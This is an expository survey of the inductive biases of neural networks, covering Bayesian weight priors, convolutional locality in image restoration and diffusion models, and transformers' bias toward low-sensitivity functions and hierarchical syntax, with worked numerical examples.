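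These changes to the weight prior matter much less than the architecture. On film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues got 86.6% accuracy with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic distribution. Changing the architecture raised accuracy by 18.5 points in the infinite-width comparison by Novak and colleagues.

Later work has strengthened some of these explanations and narrowed others. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that with heavy-tailed priors the posterior converges to the true function at the best possible rate as data accumulate, provided the likelihood has slightly less than full weight. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that cold posteriors also help in Q-learning, where a network learns to play simple video games by estimating the future reward of each action. Careful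 selection of labelled images can't be the cause in this case, because the network learns from its own play. The paper also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, temperature stops affecting predictions when the data set is large.

In the most recent comparison, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) combined four weight priors with seven approximations to the posterior that practitioners use and that take little compute. They tested these on three image data sets without augmentation. The choice of approximation mattered much more than the choice of prior, which made almost no difference. Cooling helped a lot with methods that treat every weight as an independent Gaussian, and much less with methods that keep a varied collection of whole networks. They suggest that the independent Gaussian methods exaggerate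 the uncertainty in predictions, which cooling then reduces.

No single cause explains all these results. Careful sampling without augmentation largely removes the effect in image classifiers, while crude approximations can bring it back. The clearest example of a bad weight prior comes from fully connected networks. The 2026 experiments tested only simple weight priors with fixed settings, so they don't rule out that better priors would help.

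### Stating a prior over functions

If the prior over functions is what matters, a modeller could try to state it directly, which is easy for some problems. Someone who expects daily temperatures to change smoothly over about a week could use a Gaussian process in which values d days apart have correlation exp(−d²/98). This gives 0.99 for consecutive days, 0.61 for days a week apart and 0.01 for days three weeks apart. The modeller can then adjust the distribution over a network's weights until networks with weights drawn from it produce similar curves. Ba-Hien Tran and colleagues developed a prior for neural networks in a similar way.

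Choosing a prior is harder for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and few people could say how the label should vary with them. Under the temperature kernel, two images are similar when their pixel values are close, so a picture of a frog would be quite different from the same picture shifted a few pixels. In Wilson and Izmailov's experiments, a Gaussian process with this type of kernel classified 54.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 77.4% for the best convolutional kernel. They therefore warn against forcing networks to imitate familiar Gaussian processes, since networks are useful partly because their biases are different. For images, choosing an architecture may be the most practical way to state a prior over functions.

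### Choosing invariances by marginal likelihood

A modeller who knows that a function should be invariant to some change in its input, such as reflection, can build that into the prior. A function invariant to reflection gives a photograph and its mirror image the same label. Fortuin and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal by Mark van der Wilk and colleagues to handle data augmentation in this way. From a Bayesian point of view, adding mirror images to the training data wrongly counts them as new observations, so the prior should instead favour functions that treat both versions alike.

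The modeller may not know which invariances hold. Training error can't settle the matter, because a flexible network fits the training set with or without them, but the marginal likelihood often can. Suppose the training set has ten photographs and their ten mirror images, each labelled separately as one of two classes, and the labels agree within every pair. Compare three simple priors:

| Prior | Marginal likelihood if all ten pairs agree | If nine agree and one does not |
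|---|---|---|
| All 20 labels are independent coin tosses | 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001 | 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001 |
| Both labels in a pair are always the same | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 0 |
| Both labels in a pair are the same with probability 0.9 | 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 0.0003 | 0.45⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.00004 |

When every pair agrees, strict invariance is about a thousand times as probable as independence, because it spreads its probability over far fewer possible labellings. A single disagreement rules it out, and the softer version is then the most probable. We can use the same calculation to choose a quantity such as the largest rotation that leaves a label unchanged, which matters for digits because turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

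For a real network, the marginal likelihood is an integral over millions of weights, so researchers must approximate it. The method also compares only the invariances that researchers include. It uses the training data twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it. Wilson and Izmailov note that this can make the resulting probabilities unreliable. Statisticians call this compromise empirical Bayes and have long accepted it.

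### How an implicit prior differs from a stated one

A Bayesian's prior is supposed to express someone's beliefs, but an ordinary network's prior need not. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the network's bias implicit because nobody designed the learning algorithm to have it. This is truer of some biases than others. The designers of convolutional networks intended nearby pixels to be processed together, but nobody intended a ResNet with random weights to put most photographs in the same few classes. Even explicit priors on weights don't always express beliefs, since most modellers choose an independent Gaussian for convenience.

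The two also differ in timing, because a modeller states an explicit prior before seeing the data, whereas researchers have compared architectures on public benchmarks for years and kept the ones that scored well. A popular architecture may therefore suit CIFAR-10 partly because researchers used CIFAR-10 to help select it. Fortuin and colleagues followed the same process explicitly when they took the shapes of their priors from networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and then tested the priors on those data sets.

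Picking the best of 1,000 architectures by their test scores conveys at most about 10 bits of information. The labels of 10,000 test images in ten equally common classes contain about 33,000 bits, so selection can't have stored all those labels in the architecture. It could still have favoured a general assumption that suits photographs, such as that shifted images should get similar outputs, because choosing between a few such assumptions takes only a few bits.

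Ordinary training returns one function, while a Bayesian averages over many. In the Izmailov experiment on CIFAR-10, a single network trained with SGD achieved more than 90% of the full Bayesian average's improvement over chance accuracy. Averaging therefore isn't needed to explain why a network generalises at all, though it removed more than a third of the single network's errors.

The difference matters more when the data are very noisy. In the deep image prior, a method for restoring a damaged photograph, gradient descent adjusts an untrained convolutional network to make its output match that one photograph. The output is a cleaned-up version at first, because random convolutional networks tend to produce smooth images, but with further training it reproduces the noise, so the user has to stop at the right moment. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights didn't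 prevent the network from fitting the noise. When they sampled from the posterior of the same network and averaged the resulting images, they no longer needed to stop early, and the average was closer to the clean photograph than the best image from any gradient-descent run.

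## What does a convolutional network assume about images?

The deep image prior uses no training photographs, so its bias toward clean pictures over noisy ones must come from the convolutional network and how gradient descent adjusts it. Convolution builds in the assumptions of locality (each output depends only on nearby inputs) and translation equivariance (shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount).

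### Filters, shared weights and pooling

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, then repeats this at every position. If a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 and the filter has the weights −1 and 1, the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, giving 0, 5, 0, 0, where the 5 marks an edge. Moving the edge one pixel to the right changes the row to 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 and the output to 0, 0, 5, 0. The same filter therefore detects the edge wherever it appears in the image.

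Pooling merges the responses from several positions. The largest response is 5 in both cases, so a network that keeps only the maximum gives the same output wherever the edge is. This suits classification, because moving a frog across the picture doesn't change its label.

These assumptions remove most of the weights. Suppose a layer takes a 32 × 32 colour image (3,072 numbers) and produces 64 feature maps of the same size (65,536 numbers). A fully connected layer needs 3,072 × 65,536 = 201,326,592 weights, not counting offsets. If each output depends only on a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, each output needs 27 weights and the whole layer needs about 1.8 million. If all positions in a feature map also share their weights, the layer needs only 64 × 27 = 1,728.

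Zhang and colleagues found that convolutional networks do much better even than other networks of similar size, so having fewer weights doesn't by itself explain their advantage. The way the weights are arranged has to suit the images.

Neither locality nor translation equivariance holds strictly in a full network. Each extra layer of 3 × 3 filters widens the area that an output depends on by two pixels in each dimension, so eight layers cover 17 × 17 pixels, and networks that shrink the image between layers can cover the whole image. Most networks also surround the image with zeros so that the filters fit at the border. These zeros carry information about how close a patch is to the edge, which breaks exact equivariance.

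### How many examples convolution can save

A wide enough fully connected network can compute any function that a convolutional one can, so to prove that convolution helps, theorists have to consider how the networks learn as well as what they can represent. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) gave such a proof in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, using a symmetry argument.

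A fully connected network learns to classify photographs just as well if the pixels of every training and test image are rearranged in the same random order, which makes the pictures look like static. This is because each first-layer unit takes input from every pixel, and the starting weights have the same distribution for all pixels. With SGD and Gaussian starting weights, the same holds for any rotation of the input space, meaning any mixing of the pixel values that preserves lengths and angles. The network therefore learns every rotated version of a task as quickly as the original.

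The rotation symmetry can make a learner need far more training data. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except for a single +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Under the symmetry, a prediction can depend only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. If a test input has its non-zero number in a position that never occurred in training, it is at right angles to every training input, whichever sign it has. The learner therefore treats +1 and −1 alike there and is wrong half the time. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the test inputs have their non-zero number in an unseen position, so the error is at least 25%. A network that applies one shared weight at every position and adds up the results needs to learn only the sign of that weight, which takes a single example.

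Li and colleagues proved a larger gap for a task with 2d random Gaussian inputs, where the label depends on whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. To get below a certain fixed error, a learner with the rotation symmetry needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to d², while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs doesn't depend on d. The d² arises because a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, and each label supplies at most one bit of information about them.

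They also give a version with explicit numbers, in which the target is a weighted sum of the squares of d inputs, with unknown weights. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a learner with the rotation symmetry needs at least 4.25 million examples to reach one-tenth of the squared error of always answering zero, while a suitable convolutional network needs at most 3,072.

Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry, but the order of the pixels still makes no difference to a fully connected network. For this case, Li and colleagues used a row of pixels in which two white pixels are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel. With 1,024 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 103 examples to tell the two patterns apart with an error of 25%. A convolutional network can learn to do this perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability.

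The rotation argument also applies to guess-and-check with Gaussian weights. Rotating the inputs has the same effect as rotating the first-layer weights, and rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution of those weights unchanged. The fully connected prior therefore gives a function and its rotated copies the same probability, so this handicap exists before training. However, the proofs cover tasks chosen to suit convolution and don't show how many fewer examples a convolutional network needs on photographs.

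### Restoring a picture without training data

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, tested how much a convolutional network assumes about photographs before it has learned from any. They gave a network with about two million random weights a fixed block of random noise, z, as input. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights θ to minimise

‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

where x₀ is the damaged picture and f_θ(z) is the network's output.

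Early stopping works because the network fits some pictures faster than others. Ulyanov and colleagues found that gradient descent fitted a photograph, with or without added noise, much faster than it fitted pure noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. When the target was a photograph damaged by heavy JPEG compression, the network's output was free of blocky artefacts after 2,400 steps but reproduced them by 50,000 steps.

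"Deep Image Prior" measured quality in decibels, as 20 log₁₀(255/e), where e is the typical pixel error on a scale from 0 to 255. On nine standard colour pictures with noise of size 25, or about 20 decibels, the method reached 29.22 decibels after 1,800 steps, a typical error of about 9. Averaging the outputs from the last steps and from two separate runs raised the score to 31.00. CBM3D, a leading hand-designed method, scored 31.42.

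The results also show the limits of the prior. In enlarging small pictures fourfold, the untrained network scored 29.90 decibels on one standard set, against 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on many photographs. The architecture alone therefore provided about 40% of the trained network's improvement over interpolation. It can continue edges and textures into a gap, but Ulyanov and colleagues didn't expect it to fill in a large missing part of a face, which requires knowing what faces look like.

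In 2019, Cheng and colleagues calculated the prior behind these results. It is a Gaussian process that relates the pixels of a single output picture, unlike those in earlier sections, which relate the outputs for different input images. They proved that, as the number of channels grows, the covariance between two pixels comes to depend only on the distance and direction between them. Random pictures from a network with 256 channels already looked nearly identical to samples from the matching Gaussian process.

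In this limit, correlations that fade with distance come from upsampling, which enlarges a coarse grid into a finer one so that neighbouring pixels get the same coarse values. Convolution alone doesn't produce them. With pure noise as input and plain ReLU layers, any two pixels are equally correlated however far apart they are, and the correlation rises from layer to layer as it does for two inputs at right angles in a fully connected network. The bias towards smooth images therefore depends on the network's whole design, not only its filters.

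Averaging over the posterior gave 30.81 decibels on the nine noisy pictures and removed the need for early stopping. The best version of gradient descent gave 30.33, even though Cheng and colleagues chose its stopping point by comparing the results with the clean pictures.

### Why an ideal image generator would only copy

Generating a new picture is harder than repairing an old one. To build a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to training images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and train a network to remove it by predicting the clean image. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and moves towards the network's prediction in many small steps.

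Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the observation that a model that met this training objective perfectly could never produce anything new. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, weighted by their probability. As far as the training objective is concerned, the only clean images are those in the training set. Ignoring a rescaling that diffusion models also apply, the ideal prediction for a noisy image x is

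Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where the xᵢ are the training images and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the squared distances from x to two training images are 10 and 12. When σ² is 1, the nearer image gets 2.7 times as much weight as the other. When σ² is 0.1, it gets about 22,000 times as much. Each step towards the nearer image also increases its weight further, so the process ends at an exact copy of a training image.

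Real diffusion models do produce new pictures, so they must fall short of the ideal in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli propose that convolution prevents the network from computing the ideal prediction, and they work out the best prediction it can still compute. The squared error is a sum over pixels, so they can treat each pixel separately. Under locality, the prediction for a pixel can depend only on the patch around it, so the weights compare patches instead of whole images. Under equivariance, the same rule has to serve every position, so the average includes patches from everywhere in the training images. For a noisy patch p, the best prediction of its central pixel is then

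Σ_q w_q · (central pixel of q), with w_q proportional to exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ²)

where q runs over every patch of every training image.

| Constraint on the network | What the best possible model generates |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Equivariance only | Training images, possibly shifted |
| Locality only | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches, each in any position |

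Distant parts of the picture can now come from patches in different training images. Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if the process converges, every pixel in the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. A finished picture can be any in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. A 32 × 32 grid whose opposite edges join up can be divided into 16 pairs of neighbouring columns, and each pair can be black or white, so stripes alone give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pictures.

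### How well the mosaic theory predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the resulting images. They used two kinds of convolutional network without attention, a ResNet and a U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. The formula needs a patch size for every noise level, and they calibrated these sizes to the trained networks. The best patches were large early in the process, when the image is mostly noise, and less than about 5 pixels wide near the end.

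They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than a constant. The median was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matched network on each of four data sets, and results for individual networks ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. This is a much stronger test than checking that the pictures look similar in general, because the formula predicts each picture from its own starting noise.

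The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Models trained on clothing photographs sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula often produced the same errors from the same noise. In the late steps, when patches are only a few pixels wide, nothing coordinates the number of legs across the picture. When the researchers removed the image border by joining opposite edges instead of padding with zeros, both the networks and the formula produced textures more often than recognisable digits.

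Many diffusion models also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the local theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that memorises. The network's picture often resembled the predicted mosaic but contained a more coherent object. Local assumptions therefore account for part of what such a network does, but the theory does not yet explain the rest.

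### Does locality come from the network or the photographs?

The ResNet's outputs can depend on at most 17 × 17 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, so its architecture enforces locality. The U-Net's can depend on the whole image, but it mostly behaved locally too. On CelebA, a set of aligned celebrity faces, the U-Net also departed from equivariance, and the version of the formula that keeps patches in their original positions predicted its outputs better.

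In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that networks learn locality from the correlations between pixels. They start with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums of the noisy pixels. It splits an image into independent patterns of variation and multiplies each by λ²/(λ² + σ²), where λ² is the pattern's variance across the data set and σ² is the variance of the noise.

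A two-pixel example shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their shared brightness then has variance 1.9 and their difference has variance 0.1. With noise of variance 1, the filter keeps 66% of the shared brightness and 9% of the difference, so it estimates each pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. With noise of variance 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at every noise level. In photographs, correlation is strongest between nearby pixels, so the filter uses a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise falls, as the trained networks do.

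Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar response patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter's, although a transformer has no built-in locality. On aligned faces, the pattern changed with the pixel's position and followed long-range correlations, such as the one between the two eyes.

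They also changed the data while keeping the type of network fixed. They added a faint W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a single random colour for each image, so that the pixels within the W became correlated. A U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped response pattern at low noise levels. This is good evidence that a convolutional network can learn a non-local pattern when the data contain one.

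Finally, they built their own formula, which compares images only at the pixels to which the Wiener filter gives noticeable weight. They tested it against a U-Net without attention:

| Prediction (r² with the trained network) | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser, which memorises | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Patch formula of Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
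| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Formula of Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The patch formula scored far lower here on CIFAR-10 than the 0.90 Kamb and Ganguli reported for their own U-Net. The two groups used different networks and implementations, so the comparison within the table is more reliable than the comparison between papers. The newer formula's score also varies considerably with an adjustable setting, the threshold for "noticeable" weight. All the formulas score well below a second trained network on CIFAR-10 and the digits, so much of what the networks have in common remains unexplained.

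Pixel correlations can't fully explain how trained networks produce new pictures, because the ideal denoiser is derived from the same photographs and memorises them. The Wiener filter avoids memorising them only because it has to be linear, which is itself an inductive bias. Something must also stop a trained network from reaching the ideal solution. The similarity between the U-Net and the transformer suggests that the cause is something they share, perhaps a tendency towards nearly linear behaviour, rather than convolution. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also cites research in which models with different designs tended to produce similar images after training on the same data.

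The two accounts are therefore largely compatible. Kamb and Ganguli explain how local predictions turn a finite training set into new pictures, and why those pictures sometimes have extra limbs, but they have to measure the patch size. Lukoianov and colleagues explain the size and shape of the neighbourhoods, including in networks that aren't forced to be local. Training may also matter. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the architecture as determining which functions are available and the optimiser as selecting one. Its experiments use only U-Nets, on the grounds that a controlled comparison of architectures is delicate.

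### Pictures with only a few possible values

The mosaic theory also extends to discrete diffusion, in which each pixel takes one of K values and noise replaces some pixels with random ones. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, derived the best local and equivariant prediction for this case. It is again a weighted vote among training patches, but the weight now depends on how many pixels differ from the noisy patch. If d pixels differ, the weight is proportional to e^(−βd), where

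β = log(1 + αK / (1 − α))

and α is the probability that the noise leaves a pixel alone. With two possible values and α = 0.5, β is log 3, so each mismatch divides a patch's weight by three. With α = 0.9, each mismatch divides it by 19.

Bechara and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 5,000 images and checked how often the network and the formula gave the same most likely value for a pixel. With two possible values and 5 × 5 patches, they matched 99.12% of the time on handwritten digits and 97.52% on CIFAR-10. With eight values and 7 × 7 patches, the match rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 82.48%. The first setting allows about 34 million possible patches and the second about 10⁴⁴, while 5,000 CIFAR-10 images contain only about 5 million. When no training patch is a close match, the network's prediction depends more on biases that the formula leaves out. The gap narrowed as the researchers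 added training images.

Masked diffusion, which hides pixels instead of changing them, shows those other biases more clearly. The visible pixels are free of noise, so the ideal local prediction uses only training patches that match all of them exactly, and it is undefined if there are none. Trained networks also use patches that match approximately. Bechara and colleagues could describe this by putting a finite β back into the formula, but they had to fit its value to each trained network. For CIFAR-10 with eight values, the fitted β fell from 4.4 for 3 × 3 patches to 1.6 for 7 × 7 patches, so the networks tolerated more mismatches as exact matches became rarer. The researchers attribute that tolerance, which locality and equivariance don't determine, to the architecture and training together.

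## What does a transformer assume about language?

A convolutional network combines only neighbouring pixels in each layer. A transformer can combine any two parts of its input in a single layer. This suits text, because a verb may depend on a noun many words earlier. The transformer has no fixed neighbourhood, so its assumptions about language must come from other parts of its design or from how it learns.

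### What attention builds in

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. To update the vector xᵢ of token i, a component called an attention head gives every token j a score, turns the scores into weights and mixes the tokens accordingly:

- score: aᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ)
- weight: wᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₛ exp(aᵢₛ)
- output: Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Vxⱼ

Training adjusts the matrices Q, K and V. Each layer runs several heads side by side, adds their outputs to the token's old vector and passes the result through a small fully connected network. The layer uses the same matrices at every position.

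Suppose a language model must choose between "do" and "does" after "the dogs that don't swim". If an attention head gives "dogs" a score of 3 and each of the other four words a score of 0, "dogs" gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 4) = 0.83. This weight depends on the number of competing words, not on how far "dogs" is from the end. In a text of 300 words, a score of 3 gives "dogs" a weight of only 0.06, and "dogs" would need a score of 7.3 to get back to 0.83. Unless its scores grow with the length of the text, a head averages over many words and each has little effect on the result.

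The three formulas also ignore word order. On their own, they would give "dog" the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Designers therefore add a position encoding, a vector that depends on the token's position. In GPT-2 these vectors start as random numbers, so before training, the vector for position 5 is no more similar to the one for position 6 than to the one for position 60. Li and colleagues' argument about rearranged pixels then also applies to a transformer that reads a whole text at once. Such a transformer would learn equally well if the positions in every text were rearranged in the same fixed way.

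That symmetry doesn't hold for a language model, which predicts each token from the earlier ones. The model can't attend to later tokens, so information flows only forward through the text, which gives the model some evidence of word order even without position encodings. But this design includes no rules about phrases or grammar, and it doesn't favour nearby words.

### Functions whose output rarely flips

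A transformer can still have biases that nobody designed, and the best studied concerns sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of symbols that would each change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For example, the majority function on 21 binary symbols outputs whichever of 0 or 1 is more common. Flipping one symbol changes the output only if the other 20 split evenly, which happens 17.6% of the time, so the average sensitivity is 21 × 0.176 = 3.7.

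| Function of 21 symbols | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Copy the first symbol | 1 |
| Majority | 3.7 |
| Typical random function | 10.5 |
| Parity | 21 |

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. They drew random weights for both and estimated the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights uniformly from −10 to 10, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. Under a uniform prior over functions, nearly every function drawn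 would have about half the maximum sensitivity.

The difference persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both kinds fitted every label and became more sensitive during training, but the transformers ended up less sensitive.

They then tried a task with a low-sensitivity answer, the parity of 4 particular bits among 40. With 30,000 training examples, transformers learned it almost perfectly, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted all the training examples but stayed close to chance on new ones. However, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, since they can keep a running parity in memory, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data.

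### Why parity is fragile in a transformer

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced this preference to the architecture. If a head attends equally to 100 bits, it outputs their average. Flipping one bit changes that average by only 0.01 but always reverses the parity, so later layers must magnify tiny differences. Large weights can do this, as can layer normalisation when its input has a very small spread. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer needs at least one of the two to compute a highly sensitive function, and that for parity the amount needed grows with the length of the input.

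Magnification also makes the network fragile. Hahn and Rofin measured this by its sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random nudge to the weights. For a function with outputs +1 and −1 and average sensitivity s on inputs of length n, they proved that on very long inputs

sharpness ≥ s/n − ε

where ε shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, s/n is 1. A network that answered 0 to everything would also have a squared error of 1, so on average the nudged network is no better than one that ignores its input. This is true however small the nudge is, provided the inputs are long enough. For majority, s/n falls towards zero as the input grows, and the theorem predicts no such fragility.

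Transformers that compute parity-like functions must therefore occupy a small volume of parameter space, which explains why random draws seldom produce them. It may also explain why training favors less sensitive functions, since gradient descent tends to settle in flat regions. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length, while for majority and other less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. They also trained transformers on up to half of the 1,024 possible strings of 10 bits, labelled by a random function. The function the transformers learned across all 1,024 strings was less sensitive than the true one, and fitting it took a flatter solution than fitting the true one.

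The proof covers transformers that read the whole input at once, on very long inputs. It describes the loss surface, not the path training takes, and applies only to answers computed in one pass. If the network instead writes out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness then stayed low even at around 300 bits.

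A 2021 study cited by Bhattamishra and colleagues found that practical language tasks typically have much lower sensitivity than parity. In judging whether a film review is favourable, for example, swapping "good" for "bad" may reverse the answer, but changing most other words won't. But when Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on two collections of film reviews, the transformers did not consistently have lower sensitivity. They also caution that transformers may have displaced recurrent networks because transformers handle long-distance dependencies well and train efficiently. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work that extends the sensitivity measure beyond binary functions and links low sensitivity to flatter solutions and greater robustness.

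### Two rules for making a question

Grammar allows a more specific test. English turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, or helping verb, to the front. A learner could infer that it should move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or that it should move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules agree on many sentences and differ on others:

| | Agree | Differ |
|---|---|---|
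| Statement | The dogs do chase the cat that doesn't swim. | The dogs that don't swim do bark. |
| Move the main-clause auxiliary | Do the dogs chase the cat that doesn't swim? | Do the dogs that don't swim bark? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Do the dogs chase the cat that doesn't swim? | Don't the dogs that swim do bark? |

The main-clause rule is hierarchical, because it treats "the dogs that don't swim" as one unit, while the first-auxiliary rule is linear. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that people must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because all children learn it even though they rarely hear questions that distinguish it from the linear one.

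In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks only on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules differ. They used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, and tree-structured networks, which combine words into phrases by following a diagram of the sentence. Because the networks often garbled the rest of the question, they scored only how often the first word was the main-clause auxiliary.

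A second task checked whether any preference was general. The network had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. "Swims" agrees with the subject, "zebra", and "swim" agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". The training sentences again fitted both rules. The scores are medians over 100 runs:

| Network | Questions, hierarchical rule | Tense, hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, best of three versions | 5% | 4% |
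| Simple recurrent network, one type of attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU (a relative of the LSTM), another type of attention | 78% | 0% |
| Tree-structured, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured, same branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

Only the network that received correct trees chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks. A tree structure alone wasn't enough, and neither was adding brackets around phrases in the input of an ordinary recurrent network. These preferences were soft. When McCoy and colleagues included questions that distinguished the two rules, both the recurrent and the tree-structured networks learned whichever rule the data supported. The simple recurrent network's score on questions also ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the random seed.

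Jackson Petty and Robert Frank tested transformers, which McCoy and colleagues had not done, and reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that the models had a strong bias toward the linear rule. They concluded that transformers succeed on grammar mainly because of huge training sets, not because of a suitable architecture.

That conclusion depended on stopping training once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training for 300,000 steps on the same two tasks. Average accuracy on the decisive sentences rose from under 40% to nearly 90% for questions, and from under 50% to nearly 80% for tense. They tried networks of 2 to 10 layers, with ten random seeds for each depth. Most runs at intermediate depths eventually learned the hierarchical rule, but very shallow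 and very deep networks rarely or never did.

The architecture's prior alone doesn't easily explain this. The training sentences and the architecture stayed the same, and both rules fitted the data throughout, so a Bayesian posterior would have given the same answer at any point. A finding in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) may help explain the delay. Transformers trained on artificial sequences generated from trees learned correlations between nearby symbols first and more distant ones later. If English works the same way, stopping training early favours rules about neighbouring words.

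The training objective also affects which rule a transformer learns. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on ambiguous data and found that the networks consistently learned the hierarchical rule when they had to predict every word of the statement as well as the question, as ordinary language models do. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, connect this result to Bayesian learning from indirect evidence. The same kinds of phrase appear as subjects and as objects, so a hierarchical grammar can describe them once and reuse the description, while a linear one has to repeat it. Training to predict whole sentences therefore favors the shorter description, even if no question in the training set requires it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a version of the test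 that measures the average probability a model gives to the main-clause auxiliary, which can show a partial preference for one rule over the other.

### Learning scrambled English

The question test compares two rules for one construction. Another approach compares whole languages. It began as a reply to a 2023 claim by Chomsky and two colleagues that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. If that were true, the models' prior wouldn't favour human language.

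Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, made artificial languages by altering every sentence of an English corpus. Applied to "the dog sleeps near the old door", their rules give results like these:

| Language | Example |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, new for every sentence | old the sleeps door dog the near |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | near door the dog old the sleeps |
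| Fixed shuffle within groups of three | sleeps the dog old near the door |
| Every other word, then the rest | the sleeps the door dog near old |
| Full reversal | door old the near sleeps dog the |
| Verb ending moved four words later | the dog sleep near the old door -s |

For each language, they trained GPT-2 from scratch five times and measured perplexity on unseen sentences. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Unaltered English always had lower perplexity than the shuffled languages. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by shuffles fixed for each sentence length and then shuffles within small groups. Reversed sentences and displaced verb endings had only slightly higher perplexity than their English controls. In a closer test of the verb endings, GPT-2 predicted them best when they came right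 after the verb.

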